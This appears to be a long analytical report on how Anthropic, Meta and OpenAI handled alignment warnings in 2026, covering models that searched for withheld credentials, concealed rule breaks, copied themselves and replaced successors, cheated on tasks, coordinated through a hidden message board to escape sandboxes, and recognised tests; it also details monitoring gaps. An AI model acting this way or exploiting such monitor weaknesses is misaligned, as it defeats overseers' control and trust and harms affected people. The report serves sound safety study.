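Anthropic changed its training after Opus 4. It wrote scenarios modelled on the blackmail test, added tool descriptions to its safety exercises, and later created the advice conversations and stories. It probably wouldn't have produced these particular materials without the blackmail finding, although developers improve their safety training between models anyway. Kutasov and colleagues trace most of the changes between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 to failures that the audit of Opus 4 exposed.

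Whether the fix addressed the underlying cause depends on the model. For Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the training against blackmail was largely a patch, and it may have made the remaining problem harder to see. From Opus 4.5 onwards, the evidence suggests a general fix, because the same kind of training improved behaviour on a wider audit in models that could not have been trained on descriptions of the test. It is still uncertain how far the fix extends to situations that a model takes to be real.

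Outside testing also improved. AISI and Apollo both examined late snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 before its release, though at short notice, and Anthropic found no significant differences between those snapshots and the released model. In AISI's tests, which drew on the blackmail scenario, the snapshot acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4 and less than a third as often as Opus 4.1. The summer 2026 study, whose authors included researchers from AISI and Anthropic, covered released models from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8.

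Anthropic acted on the warning in these later models, though it took two attempts. In its accounts of the repair, it doesn't give a score that would have delayed a release. A score limit on the original test would now be almost useless because every new model passes it, but a limit on new scenarios could still block a release if an outsider chose them and they were realistic enough that the model rarely suspected a test.

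## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted access and the outside review of Anthropic's risk claims

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than earlier Claude models at programming and hacking. Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work. In the preceding weeks, staff had seen earlier versions of the model take reckless steps to finish their tasks and, on rare occasions, hide what they had done. This behaviour was not the main reason Anthropic restricted access.

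### Six weeks of internal use

Anthropic had previously let staff use a new snapshot as soon as it did well enough on the tests that run during training. Mythos Preview improved so much in training that the company added a 24-hour period when only a small group could use it as an agent, while a team ran about a dozen quick checks. The team replayed a week of real coding requests, ran an automated audit and a variant that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and pressed the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which it refused to do. The team caught the model claiming to have carried out steps it had not, but found no evidence of coherent hidden goals and recommended going ahead. Staff got the model on February 24.

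The worst behaviour appeared after that, during internal use, when Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. Some versions searched for credentials and permissions that the company had deliberately withheld. One published internal material against the user's wishes. Another stopped everyone's test runs when a researcher wanted only one stopped, despite a specific warning to be careful. In fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, an earlier version seemed to recognise that it had broken a rule and then tried to conceal it. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity during these episodes found patterns associated with concealment and manipulation, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous.

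Anthropic was fairly confident that Mythos Preview used unwanted means to finish its assigned work, not to pursue a separate goal. OpenAI's long-running model had the same fault. Judged only by tests of its inclination to misbehave, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used looked safer than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. Staff gave Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and watched it less closely, so its rare lapses did more damage.

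The company admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. Its review of the 24-hour check gives several reasons for this. The automated auditor could not convincingly fake the very long working sessions in which the trouble arose. A small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real work, and a one-day deadline encouraged them to look for blatant failures. Testers could also miss rare behavior. If a model conceals something in 1 of 100,000 interactions, a team that examines 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of seeing even one case. Anthropic still thought the check worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models.

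### Retraining, and how much better the final version was

Anthropic changed the model's training at several points "with these behaviors in mind", and all the severe incidents came before what turned out to be some of its most effective changes. That wording leaves open whether the company designed those changes to fix the behaviors or discovered later that they helped. Anthropic also added tests for destructive and reckless actions, and put new controls on the model's ability to share confidential material through public web pages.

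The final version did better on most measures. In Anthropic's tests, it showed less than half as much behaviour related to deception as Opus 4.6, and people trying to misuse it succeeded less than half as often. It cheated less than any earlier Claude model on coding problems that have no honest solution. Anthropic found no clear case of the final version hiding evidence of what it had done.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. With earlier versions, the monitor had found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If the true rate was one in a million and retraining did not change it, there would be about a 37% chance of finding no cover-up in a million new transcripts. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below one in a million would take about three million transcripts without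 a cover-up. The final version had been in use for less than six weeks when Anthropic published the card.

More common faults are easier to measure, and the final version only partly fixed them. The monitor had flagged attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses, and it still flagged some in the final version, though fewer. The clearest complaint from staff about that version was that it kept working on a task when it should have stopped at an obstacle and waited for a person. Anthropic described this as a more common and less destructive form of the same recklessness.

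A plausible cause is the training itself. In about 1 in 2,000 training episodes, the model tried to get round network restrictions to find data that would let it skip the assigned work. It succeeded in about 1 in 10,000 episodes. A model rewarded for doing this learns to bypass restrictions. Anthropic checks its training exercises for such loopholes before using them, but it acknowledged in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied the card, that the check had not caught every faulty exercise in time. The company also disclosed errors in its monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged them tolerable for this model, but wrote that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

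Most of the tests of the final version were held out in a loose sense, since Anthropic did not reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training. The tests were less successful at resembling real work. Anthropic had improved its coverage of long sessions only "somewhat". In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, the model's internal activity suggested it was privately considering whether it was being tested.

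Outside testers gave the model the opening of a session in which it already appeared to be sabotaging its safeguards, then checked whether it would continue. Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely to continue as earlier models. A model can score badly on this test without starting sabotage itself, because the testers wrote the first steps. The result still matters because an early mistake in a long session can affect what the model does later. In a separate outside test, Andon Labs told models to pursue only a given goal against competitors, and found Mythos Preview more aggressive than two earlier Claude models. Andon Labs tested earlier versions of Mythos Preview, so its result cannot show whether the retraining worked.

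### Why the restriction is weak evidence

Anthropic wrote that it had restricted access "largely" because of the model's hacking skills. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, an ability that would have been useful to criminals. The question is whether Anthropic would have restricted the model even if it had behaved perfectly.

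Suppose that a developer that takes misbehaviour seriously would restrict a model like this for that reason 30% of the time. Suppose also that the model's hacking ability might lead any developer to restrict it, including one that doesn't take misbehaviour seriously, and that the two reasons operate independently. The table uses the likelihood ratio to show how much the restriction should change the confidence of someone who starts out 50% sure that the developer took the misbehaviour seriously. The figures are invented.

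| Chance that hacking ability alone leads to restriction | Chance of restriction if misbehaviour is heeded | Chance if it is ignored | Ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 20% | 2.2 | 69% |
| 50% | 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 57% |
| 90% | 93% | 90% | 1.03 | 51% |

The bottom row is the realistic one for Mythos Preview. A model that can break into most computers is a good candidate for restriction even if it always follows instructions. Misbehaviour alone probably would not have led Anthropic to restrict the model, because Anthropic had put Opus 4.6, which was more prone to unwanted actions, on general sale.

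Independence is a simplification, though, because skill at hacking also makes a reckless model more dangerous, and Anthropic thought Mythos Preview probably posed more alignment risk than any model it had released before. Some of the concern about hacking may therefore have been concern about what the model would do unasked. The terms of access suggest this was a minor part. Anthropic limited partners to cybersecurity work, a restriction that addresses misuse. It also urged them not to use the model where its actions could do harm that was hard to reverse. That advice was clearly a response to the model's reckless behaviour, but partners were free to ignore it.

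Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later listed the delay of Mythos among steps that had cost the company money and made AI safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that the steps were costly but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to take several of them. Either way, Anthropic deserves credit for its caution about hacking. It is similarly hard to tell why OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, which also combined dangerous skills with worrying behaviour.

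The better evidence that Anthropic heeded this warning is that it changed the model's training, built new tests and added new controls on sharing data. A developer would have done some further training anyway, but one that dismissed the incidents would have had little reason to build tests for reckless actions. Anthropic's changes reduced the fault but did not remove it.

### How the next models reached the public

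By June 2026 Anthropic had released a successor to the public as Fable 5 and restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. The main change was Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, as one would expect if hacking was the reason for the April restriction. These safeguards may also stop a reckless model from breaking into a system on its own initiative, but they do little to stop a model from publishing a confidential file or shutting down a colleague's work.

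AISI then tested Mythos 5 with those safeguards off and internet access deliberately on, asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

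Nine of 43 runs is 21%, and with so few runs the true rate in that setting could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. This doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, since few customers ask a model to hack something with its safeguards off, but it is relevant to whether the spring retraining had fixed the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It notes that Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards. So Anthropic had known about this kind of fault, had trained against at least some forms of it, and found it again in the next generation.

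A developer that understands the cause of a fault should be able to keep it out of the next model too, and Anthropic evidently could not yet do that with Mythos 5. Because Mythos 5 is a different model with its own training, its failures do not show that the April repair failed. The final version of Mythos Preview may have been fine.

Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in the follow-up studies that Anthropic and AISI published in October. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum reported that they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models being better at noticing a test. The same doubt applied to the blackmail scores.

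### The withdrawn commitment to pause

Anthropic's rules did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview. In February 2026, the month staff first used the model, the company adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under earlier versions, it had to decide which level of safeguards each model needed, and it had committed to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. The new version dropped the commitment to slow down or stop. Anthropic must still report whether a model has crossed certain thresholds, but the policy now relies more on the company's overall judgement, published in regular Risk Reports.

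Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the change among reasons to doubt the company. Amodei replied to Calvin in October, defending the change as necessary for flexibility. His broader argument, which Mowshowitz reprinted, is that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only by building advanced models responsibly itself, that this works far better if it is at the frontier, and that a company that stopped alone would lose that influence.

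This is a coherent case for dropping the promise, but it leaves outsiders without a threshold set in advance, so they now have to trust Anthropic's judgement or find somebody who can examine it.

The loss was smaller for findings of misbehaviour, because the earlier policy set no limit on deception. Anthropic has also shown that it will slow down without a binding promise. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. In April, Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview more tightly than its policy required. Outsiders now can't tell which results, if any, would oblige it to slow training or restrict a model again.

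### What METR saw, and why it agreed

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, and METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Opus 4.6. METR again read an unredacted report and found most of the evidence clearly presented. Its main objection, published in March 2026, was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment results.

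The next review was harsher. It concerned a different risk, that AI might automate research in sensitive fields. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and its summary of the survey counted a missing answer as a "no". Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, led METR to agree that the risk was very low. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response to the review.

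In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. The assessment covered models up to July 15, mainly Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2 that the company did not plan to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that these models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most remaining misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

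Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of that argument on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

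Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

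METR's agreement that the risk was low in July is almost no evidence that Anthropic had fixed anything, because the risk from a weak model is low whether or not its developer has fixed its problems. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt something terrible, have the ability to do it, and get past the safeguards. If there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has the ability, the total risk cannot exceed 1 in 1,000, even if the alignment training and safeguards are worthless. If that chance rises to 1 in 2, the risk could be as high as 50% or much lower, depending on how good the training and safeguards are.

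The same reasoning means the conclusion holds only for a limited time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the automation of research. METR still thought the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But a company that relies on its models' limits for safety has to know where those limits are, and Anthropic and METR interpreted the evidence differently.

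### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic had acknowledged part of METR's argument before METR made it. The limitations listed in its August report included that models might be better at acting covertly than the company believed, that they might recognise tests more often, and that some harmful behaviour might be harder to find than it expected. In April, it had written that it would need to speed up its work on reducing risk.

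Anthropic's most substantial step was to give outside reviewers more access. On October 15, five days before the critical review, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, and that METR would publish the results. Anthropic said it could not make all its safety evidence public because some would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions. This addresses the complaint that reviewers see too little, but it does not resolve METR's doubts about monitoring.

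Anthropic's own disclosures gave those doubts some support. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its bioweapons filters had not been running on contractors' conversations for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz pointed to other lapses described in the August report, including a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and were not monitored. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, but they also show why a reviewer might hesitate to rely on a safeguard just because a document describes it.

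### What a review can confirm about a repair

A reviewer can use a good document to check whether the argument is coherent, whether the public version fairly represents the private one, and whether survey responses were miscounted, but not whether a retrained model still behaves recklessly in long sessions. Checking that requires running the old and new snapshots through the same long sessions and comparing the results, as Apollo Research did with shorter scenarios for Claude Opus 4. METR's October review included no such comparison and covered Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview, so it can neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's claim that the final version of Mythos Preview was greatly improved.

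Outside scrutiny can also turn up new facts less directly. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates that incident to January 2026 and says it involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

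The January incident took place before staff had begun using Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had noticed it in its logs then, it would have had a warning about reckless behaviour before the model's first day of internal use, and perhaps a better idea of what to test in those 24 hours.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, doubts that "verifying" developers' claims is the right aim for now. She argues that most of these claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that it is hard to know whether a good score on an alignment test reflects anything beyond training for the test. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could draw their own conclusions, and the public could tell a tough reviewer from a friendly one.

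The early results of deeper access show how hard that will be. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared far more internal data than the single document behind the October review. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers in November therefore had to take much of the reasoning on trust, whereas nearly all the reasoning in the October review is visible.

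## Muse Spark: a finding published and judged no obstacle to release

On April 8, 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Labs, on the Meta AI app and website. Apollo Research had tested a late version and found more evaluation awareness (recognition by the model that it was being tested) than in any model Apollo had studied before. Meta disclosed the finding on launch day and explained why it released the model anyway.

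### What Apollo found

According to Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Apollo tested a "near-launch checkpoint", so its results probably apply to the model people now use. Muse Spark often identified scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it. It sometimes named organisations such as Apollo, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Meta didn't say how often the model recognised Apollo's tests. Apollo had seen clear references to testing in 58% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rate for Muse Spark was presumably higher.

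The safety report is dated April 28, twenty days after the launch. Built In's *Muse Spark Is Meta's Biggest AI Bet Yet* still called the report "upcoming" after the model was out. Until the report came out, outsiders apparently had little more to rely on than one paragraph of the launch post.

Apollo also found that Muse Spark misled people or concealed something in 8% of runs on average when tests gave it a goal without pressing it to pursue that goal at all costs. When Apollo set it impossible coding tasks, it falsely claimed 30% of the time that it had finished them. Under strong pressure to achieve a goal, it often copied itself to another server and replaced its successor. Apollo warned that all such results were hard to interpret, because the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was being honest because it had recognised the test.

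### A warning about the tests

Most warnings concern something bad that a model did. Evaluation awareness matters because it makes good behaviour in a test much weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It isn't bad in itself, and a model that notices a very contrived scenario may just be perceptive.

Suppose an honest model passes a set of tests 95% of the time, and a deceptive model that doesn't recognise the tests passes 10% of the time. Someone who starts out 50% sure that a model is honest should be about 90% sure after it passes. Now suppose the deceptive model recognises the tests 80% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It will pass 82% of the time, so the same score should raise confidence only to 54%.

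A model's suspicion that it is being tested casts less doubt on bad results than on good ones. If Muse Spark behaves well when it suspects a test, the 8% may be too low. Meta pointed out that it could also be too high, if fictional scenarios provoke misbehaviour that real ones would not.

### How Meta followed it up

Meta had an AI model read the reasoning Muse Spark wrote during Meta's own alignment tests and flag any sign that Muse Spark suspected it was being tested. The average rate of suspicion was 17.6% on public tests and 1.0% on tests Meta had kept private. Muse Spark's training data may have included material about the public tests, or the private tests may have been more realistic.

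Meta then compared runs in which the model voiced suspicion with runs in which it did not. The table shows the five tests with at least 100 runs of the first kind.

| Test and what it measures | Suspicious runs | Result when suspicious | Result otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench: declines to answer when it should | 100 of 1,178 | 82% | 57% |
| CharXiv: invents details of a missing image | 208 of 2,978 | 14% | 32% |
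| IHEval: obeys the right instruction when two conflict | 621 of 9,131 | 87% | 82% |
| DeceptionBench: helps a user deceive someone | 321 of 898 | 1% | 2% |
| DeceptionBench, longer conversations | 212 of 595 | 2% | 2% |

The model did significantly better on the first three when it was suspicious. Meta summarised this as an effect in 3 of 20 evaluations, but the 20 include tests in which the model showed no awareness, and Meta compared results on only ten. Several of those ten had too few suspicious runs to reveal much, including the sycophancy test, which had three. Meta found an effect in more than half of the tests with enough suspicious runs to give a reasonable chance of seeing one.

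The effect on Meta's overall scores was still small. Suspicious runs made up 8.5% of AbstentionBench, so a gap of about 26 points raised the total score by about two points. The DeceptionBench results are also somewhat reassuring, because Muse Spark rarely helped with a deception even when it voiced no suspicion.

As Meta acknowledged, this method cannot establish cause. An obvious trick question may be easier both to recognise as a test and to answer well, which would exaggerate the effect of awareness. The effect would be understated if the model sometimes suspected a test without writing this down. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it thinks a situation is real and in 2% when it suspects a test. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 600 of 1,000 runs but writes this down in only 200. Using this method, Meta would find misbehaviour in 2% of those 200 runs and 11% of the other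 800, a gap of 9 percentage points when the true gap is 18.

The published comparison also left out Agentic Misalignment, the set of tests that includes the blackmail scenario. Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7% of those runs, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. That was a bad result whether or not the model recognised the tests, but readers could not tell whether recognising them had lowered the rate.

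### The case for going ahead

Meta concluded in the launch post that Apollo's finding was "not a blocking concern for release, though it warrants further research". It argued mainly that the tests the launch depended on were sound. In tests of knowledge useful for chemical and biological weapons, Muse Spark voiced suspicion in at most 2.1% of runs. Meta also checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming, and found that it scored in line with comparable models.

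This argument is good but limited. Meta had already concluded that the model might be dangerous in chemistry and biology without safeguards, and had added them. If Muse Spark had been hiding some of its knowledge to avoid restrictions, it was restricted anyway.

The argument is weaker for hacking. Meta rated that risk "moderate or lower" largely because Muse Spark scored well below its rivals, but a model hiding its ability would also score low. Meta's main checks for deliberate underperformance covered only chemistry and biology, as did its measurements of whether the model suspected, without being asked, that a dangerous-capability test was a test. When Meta asked the model directly whether hacking tasks were tests, it correctly identified 36% of them. Meta's reassurance therefore did not address the possibility that Muse Spark hid some hacking skill, though none of this shows that it did.

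Meta also argued that Muse Spark would do little harm as a chatbot even if its alignment scores made it look better aligned than it was. Meta AI could not send emails or take high-risk actions, so a tendency to blackmail executives could do little damage. This is a sensible reason to accept more uncertainty about a chatbot than about an autonomous agent. It applies less well to the selected users given a private preview through an API, a connection that lets developers build the model into their own software. Limits on the chatbot's actions also offer little protection against a model that lies to the person it is talking to.

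### What Meta could have done

The most direct response would have been to repeat the important alignment tests in a form that Muse Spark did not recognise as tests. Meta knew that its private tests aroused far less suspicion, so it could have written private versions of the public ones. It had also given early versions to a small percentage of users before the full launch, and their conversations, with suitable privacy protections, could have supplied realistic scenarios. If Muse Spark had been as honest in those scenarios as in the public tests, Meta would have had a strong answer to Apollo.

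Meta could also have studied the model's internal activity, for example by suppressing its awareness of being tested, as Anthropic had done with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppression can disturb other things in the model, so the results need careful interpretation, but it addresses the cause more directly than sorting runs by what the model wrote.

The easiest response would have been to claim less. For example, Meta could have stopped citing its public DeceptionBench score as evidence of honesty, since the model suspected a test in more than a third of runs. Meta did warn in the safety report that test awareness made some results less reliable, but it still listed "low deception rates" among the model's strengths in the opening summary.

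### Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Two months earlier, Apollo had met the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 and responded more cautiously. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic published this explanation in the system card.

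That statement was more useful than a clean score would have been, because nobody can mistake a missing assessment for a pass, while a reader who sees that a model schemed in 2% of runs may remember the number and forget the caveat. Apollo did supply figures for Muse Spark, and Meta argued that it was important to report them to track changes between models. Both approaches are defensible, provided the caveat appears next to any figures. Meta put Apollo's fullest warning about the 8% in a footnote.

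Anthropic did not wait for the further experiments either before releasing Opus 4.6 that February. METR soon raised the same doubt as Apollo. Anthropic did have other evidence, including studies of the model's internal activity, and it continued to suppress awareness in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview. It was better equipped than Meta to investigate the problem, but there is no public sign that Apollo's refusal changed the release of Opus 4.6.

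### Disclosure without change

No public evidence shows that Apollo's finding changed Muse Spark, its safeguards, its audience or its release date. Meta investigated the warning and then released the model anyway, for reasons that were mostly sound for a chatbot.

The investigation is some evidence that Meta took the finding seriously, because Meta could have published Apollo's sentence without looking into it further. But Meta never stated what result would have made it delay the release. Its safety framework set limits for catastrophic risks but not for how often a model could recognise an alignment test. Meta might have made the same decision if the effect had appeared in six evaluations instead of three, as long as the results of the chemical and biological tests looked acceptable.

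Disclosing the finding was still useful. Anyone who read the safety report could discount Muse Spark's scores on public tests, and other developers learned that private tests aroused less suspicion. Meta had promised that these reports would explain "where our evaluations fell short, and how we closed those gaps". In April it explained the shortfall but had not closed the gap.

### Whether later models changed anything

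In June, Meta released Muse Spark Contemplating, a version that has several AI agents reason about a problem together. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covered a narrower set of tests and had no section on evaluation awareness.

Muse Spark 1.1 followed on July 9. Meta now offered the model to outside developers, who could connect it to tools and let it act on their behalf, so the argument that it was only a chatbot no longer applied. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the company repeated the awareness check and this time included Agentic Misalignment. The rate of harmful actions there had fallen from 47.7% to 1.1%, but the model suspected a test in 75% of runs. It acted harmfully in 0.3% of the suspicious runs and 4.1% of the others. (Meta's discussion wrongly attributes the figure of about 4% to the suspicious runs.)

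Test recognition alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. If the new model still acted harmfully 47.7% of the time when it believed the situation was real, it would have to have silently recognised the test in more than 90% of the runs with no written suspicion to bring their rate down to 4.1%. That is possible, but it is more likely that the model's behaviour changed too. Meta had said in April that it was working to reduce this behaviour before any release as an agent, and it evidently did. It did not explain how, so outsiders can't tell whether it trained the model on similar scenarios, which Anthropic later found to be a poor general fix.

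The July report also contained new tests that come closer to addressing Apollo's finding. AI auditors put Muse Spark 1.1 through hundreds of varied scenarios, keeping up the pressure and adapting to its replies. Another model rated Muse Spark 1.1's awareness of being tested at 1.04 on average, on a scale where 1 means none. Muse Spark 1.1 broke at least one of Meta's behavioural requirements in about 19% of the scenarios, counting the worst of six attempts at each. It often refused correctly at first, then gave in after accepting a forged approval. These tests are more informative than a public test the model passes almost every time, because it sometimes fails them and doesn't seem to recognise that it is being tested.

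Meta did not present these audits as a response to Apollo, and developers were adopting such tools anyway. The awareness rating and the 75% figure came from different methods, so they are not directly comparable. But the audits are the best sign that Meta's testing improved after April.

There was less progress on awareness itself. On DeceptionBench, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it suspected a test fell from about 36% to 29%. Meta still relied on the model's written reasoning and, three months after promising further research, still called its investigation "initial". It reported no new tests by Apollo in its sections on scheming, deliberate underperformance and evaluation awareness, so Apollo, the outside group that raised the warning, had not checked whether the newer model deserved more trust. In October, Meta released a more capable series, which *Muse Wonder* (2026)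 introduces as a leader in personal and professional agents. Such agents need much stronger evidence of good behaviour than a chatbot did in April.

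## GPT-6 Astra: a delay, new safeguards and a release with adverse findings

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Astra can work on its own for many hours, finding unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and building attacks on them, so OpenAI could not argue, as Meta could about its chatbot Muse Spark, that the model had little power to do harm. OpenAI received several warnings before the release. It acted much more thoroughly on the most dramatic one, which concerned other models, than on two that concerned Astra itself.

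### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, using computers that should have had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls, traded tips by leaving messages in a shared software service, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, played a smaller part, and Astra played none.

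The models were mainly trying to cheat. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the models discussed in their messages. OpenAI found that the models rarely gave up on a task, even a hopeless one, and that training had reinforced similar cheating in the research model.

OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to intervene. In late May an internal team saw a model using the improvised message board and reaching the internet, but this warning did not reach the people who could have acted on it. The people who dealt with a related security incident on July 5 did not realize the board existed. Their repairs happened to wipe it, but they restarted the tests, and by July 8 the models had built another. OpenAI was also not running its monitors on these tests. It later calculated that its current system would have alerted the security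 team more than a day before the break-in.

### What the August pause was for

Right after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then let work resume case by case.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

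On August 18 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. On September 1 the company confirmed that Astra was "Critical", and it released the model two days later.

The August 18 announcement gave both the intrusion and Astra's hacking ability as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links them to separate measures. The two-week pause followed the intrusion, and OpenAI used it to secure its training systems, widen its monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. The tests of Astra led to the tighter controls on that model. OpenAI also addressed the monitoring gap that the intrusion had exposed by requiring monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools in training or testing. Because of the tests of Astra, it also required monitoring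 from August 7 whenever Astra used tools for any other purpose.

So the pause was mostly a response to the misbehaviour of other models, and partly to the finding that Astra was good at hacking. The hacking finding was about capability, so it was not a warning in the sense used here, but it was the only finding for which OpenAI had set a threshold in advance. Axios suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability, although Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April for much the same reason.

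The delay used computing power and held up research. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models needed, and many research jobs were still waiting in mid-August to move to more secure systems. OpenAI's announcements give no original release date for Astra, so it is hard to tell how late the model was. But the company used the time for repairs, so the delay counts in its favour.

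### New safeguards and limited access

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company began requiring Astra-class models to go through a period of restricted use and pass an alignment test before staff could use them widely as coding agents. OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of the model and isolated risky work from the internet.

OpenAI added a version of its internal monitor for customers, which reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a session. Because the monitor runs alongside the model, a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. For some API requests, it can send an alert but cannot stop the work.

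OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that OpenAI initially limited access to selected organisations. OpenAI's own documents describe a narrower restriction. The general public could use Astra, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Vetted defenders would get that access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a trial attack on a known flaw under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

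As with Mythos Preview, this restriction mainly addresses misuse. The people with fuller access are the most likely to give Astra difficult hacking tasks, though they are still subject to monitoring.

### OpenAI's tests of whether Astra stays within bounds

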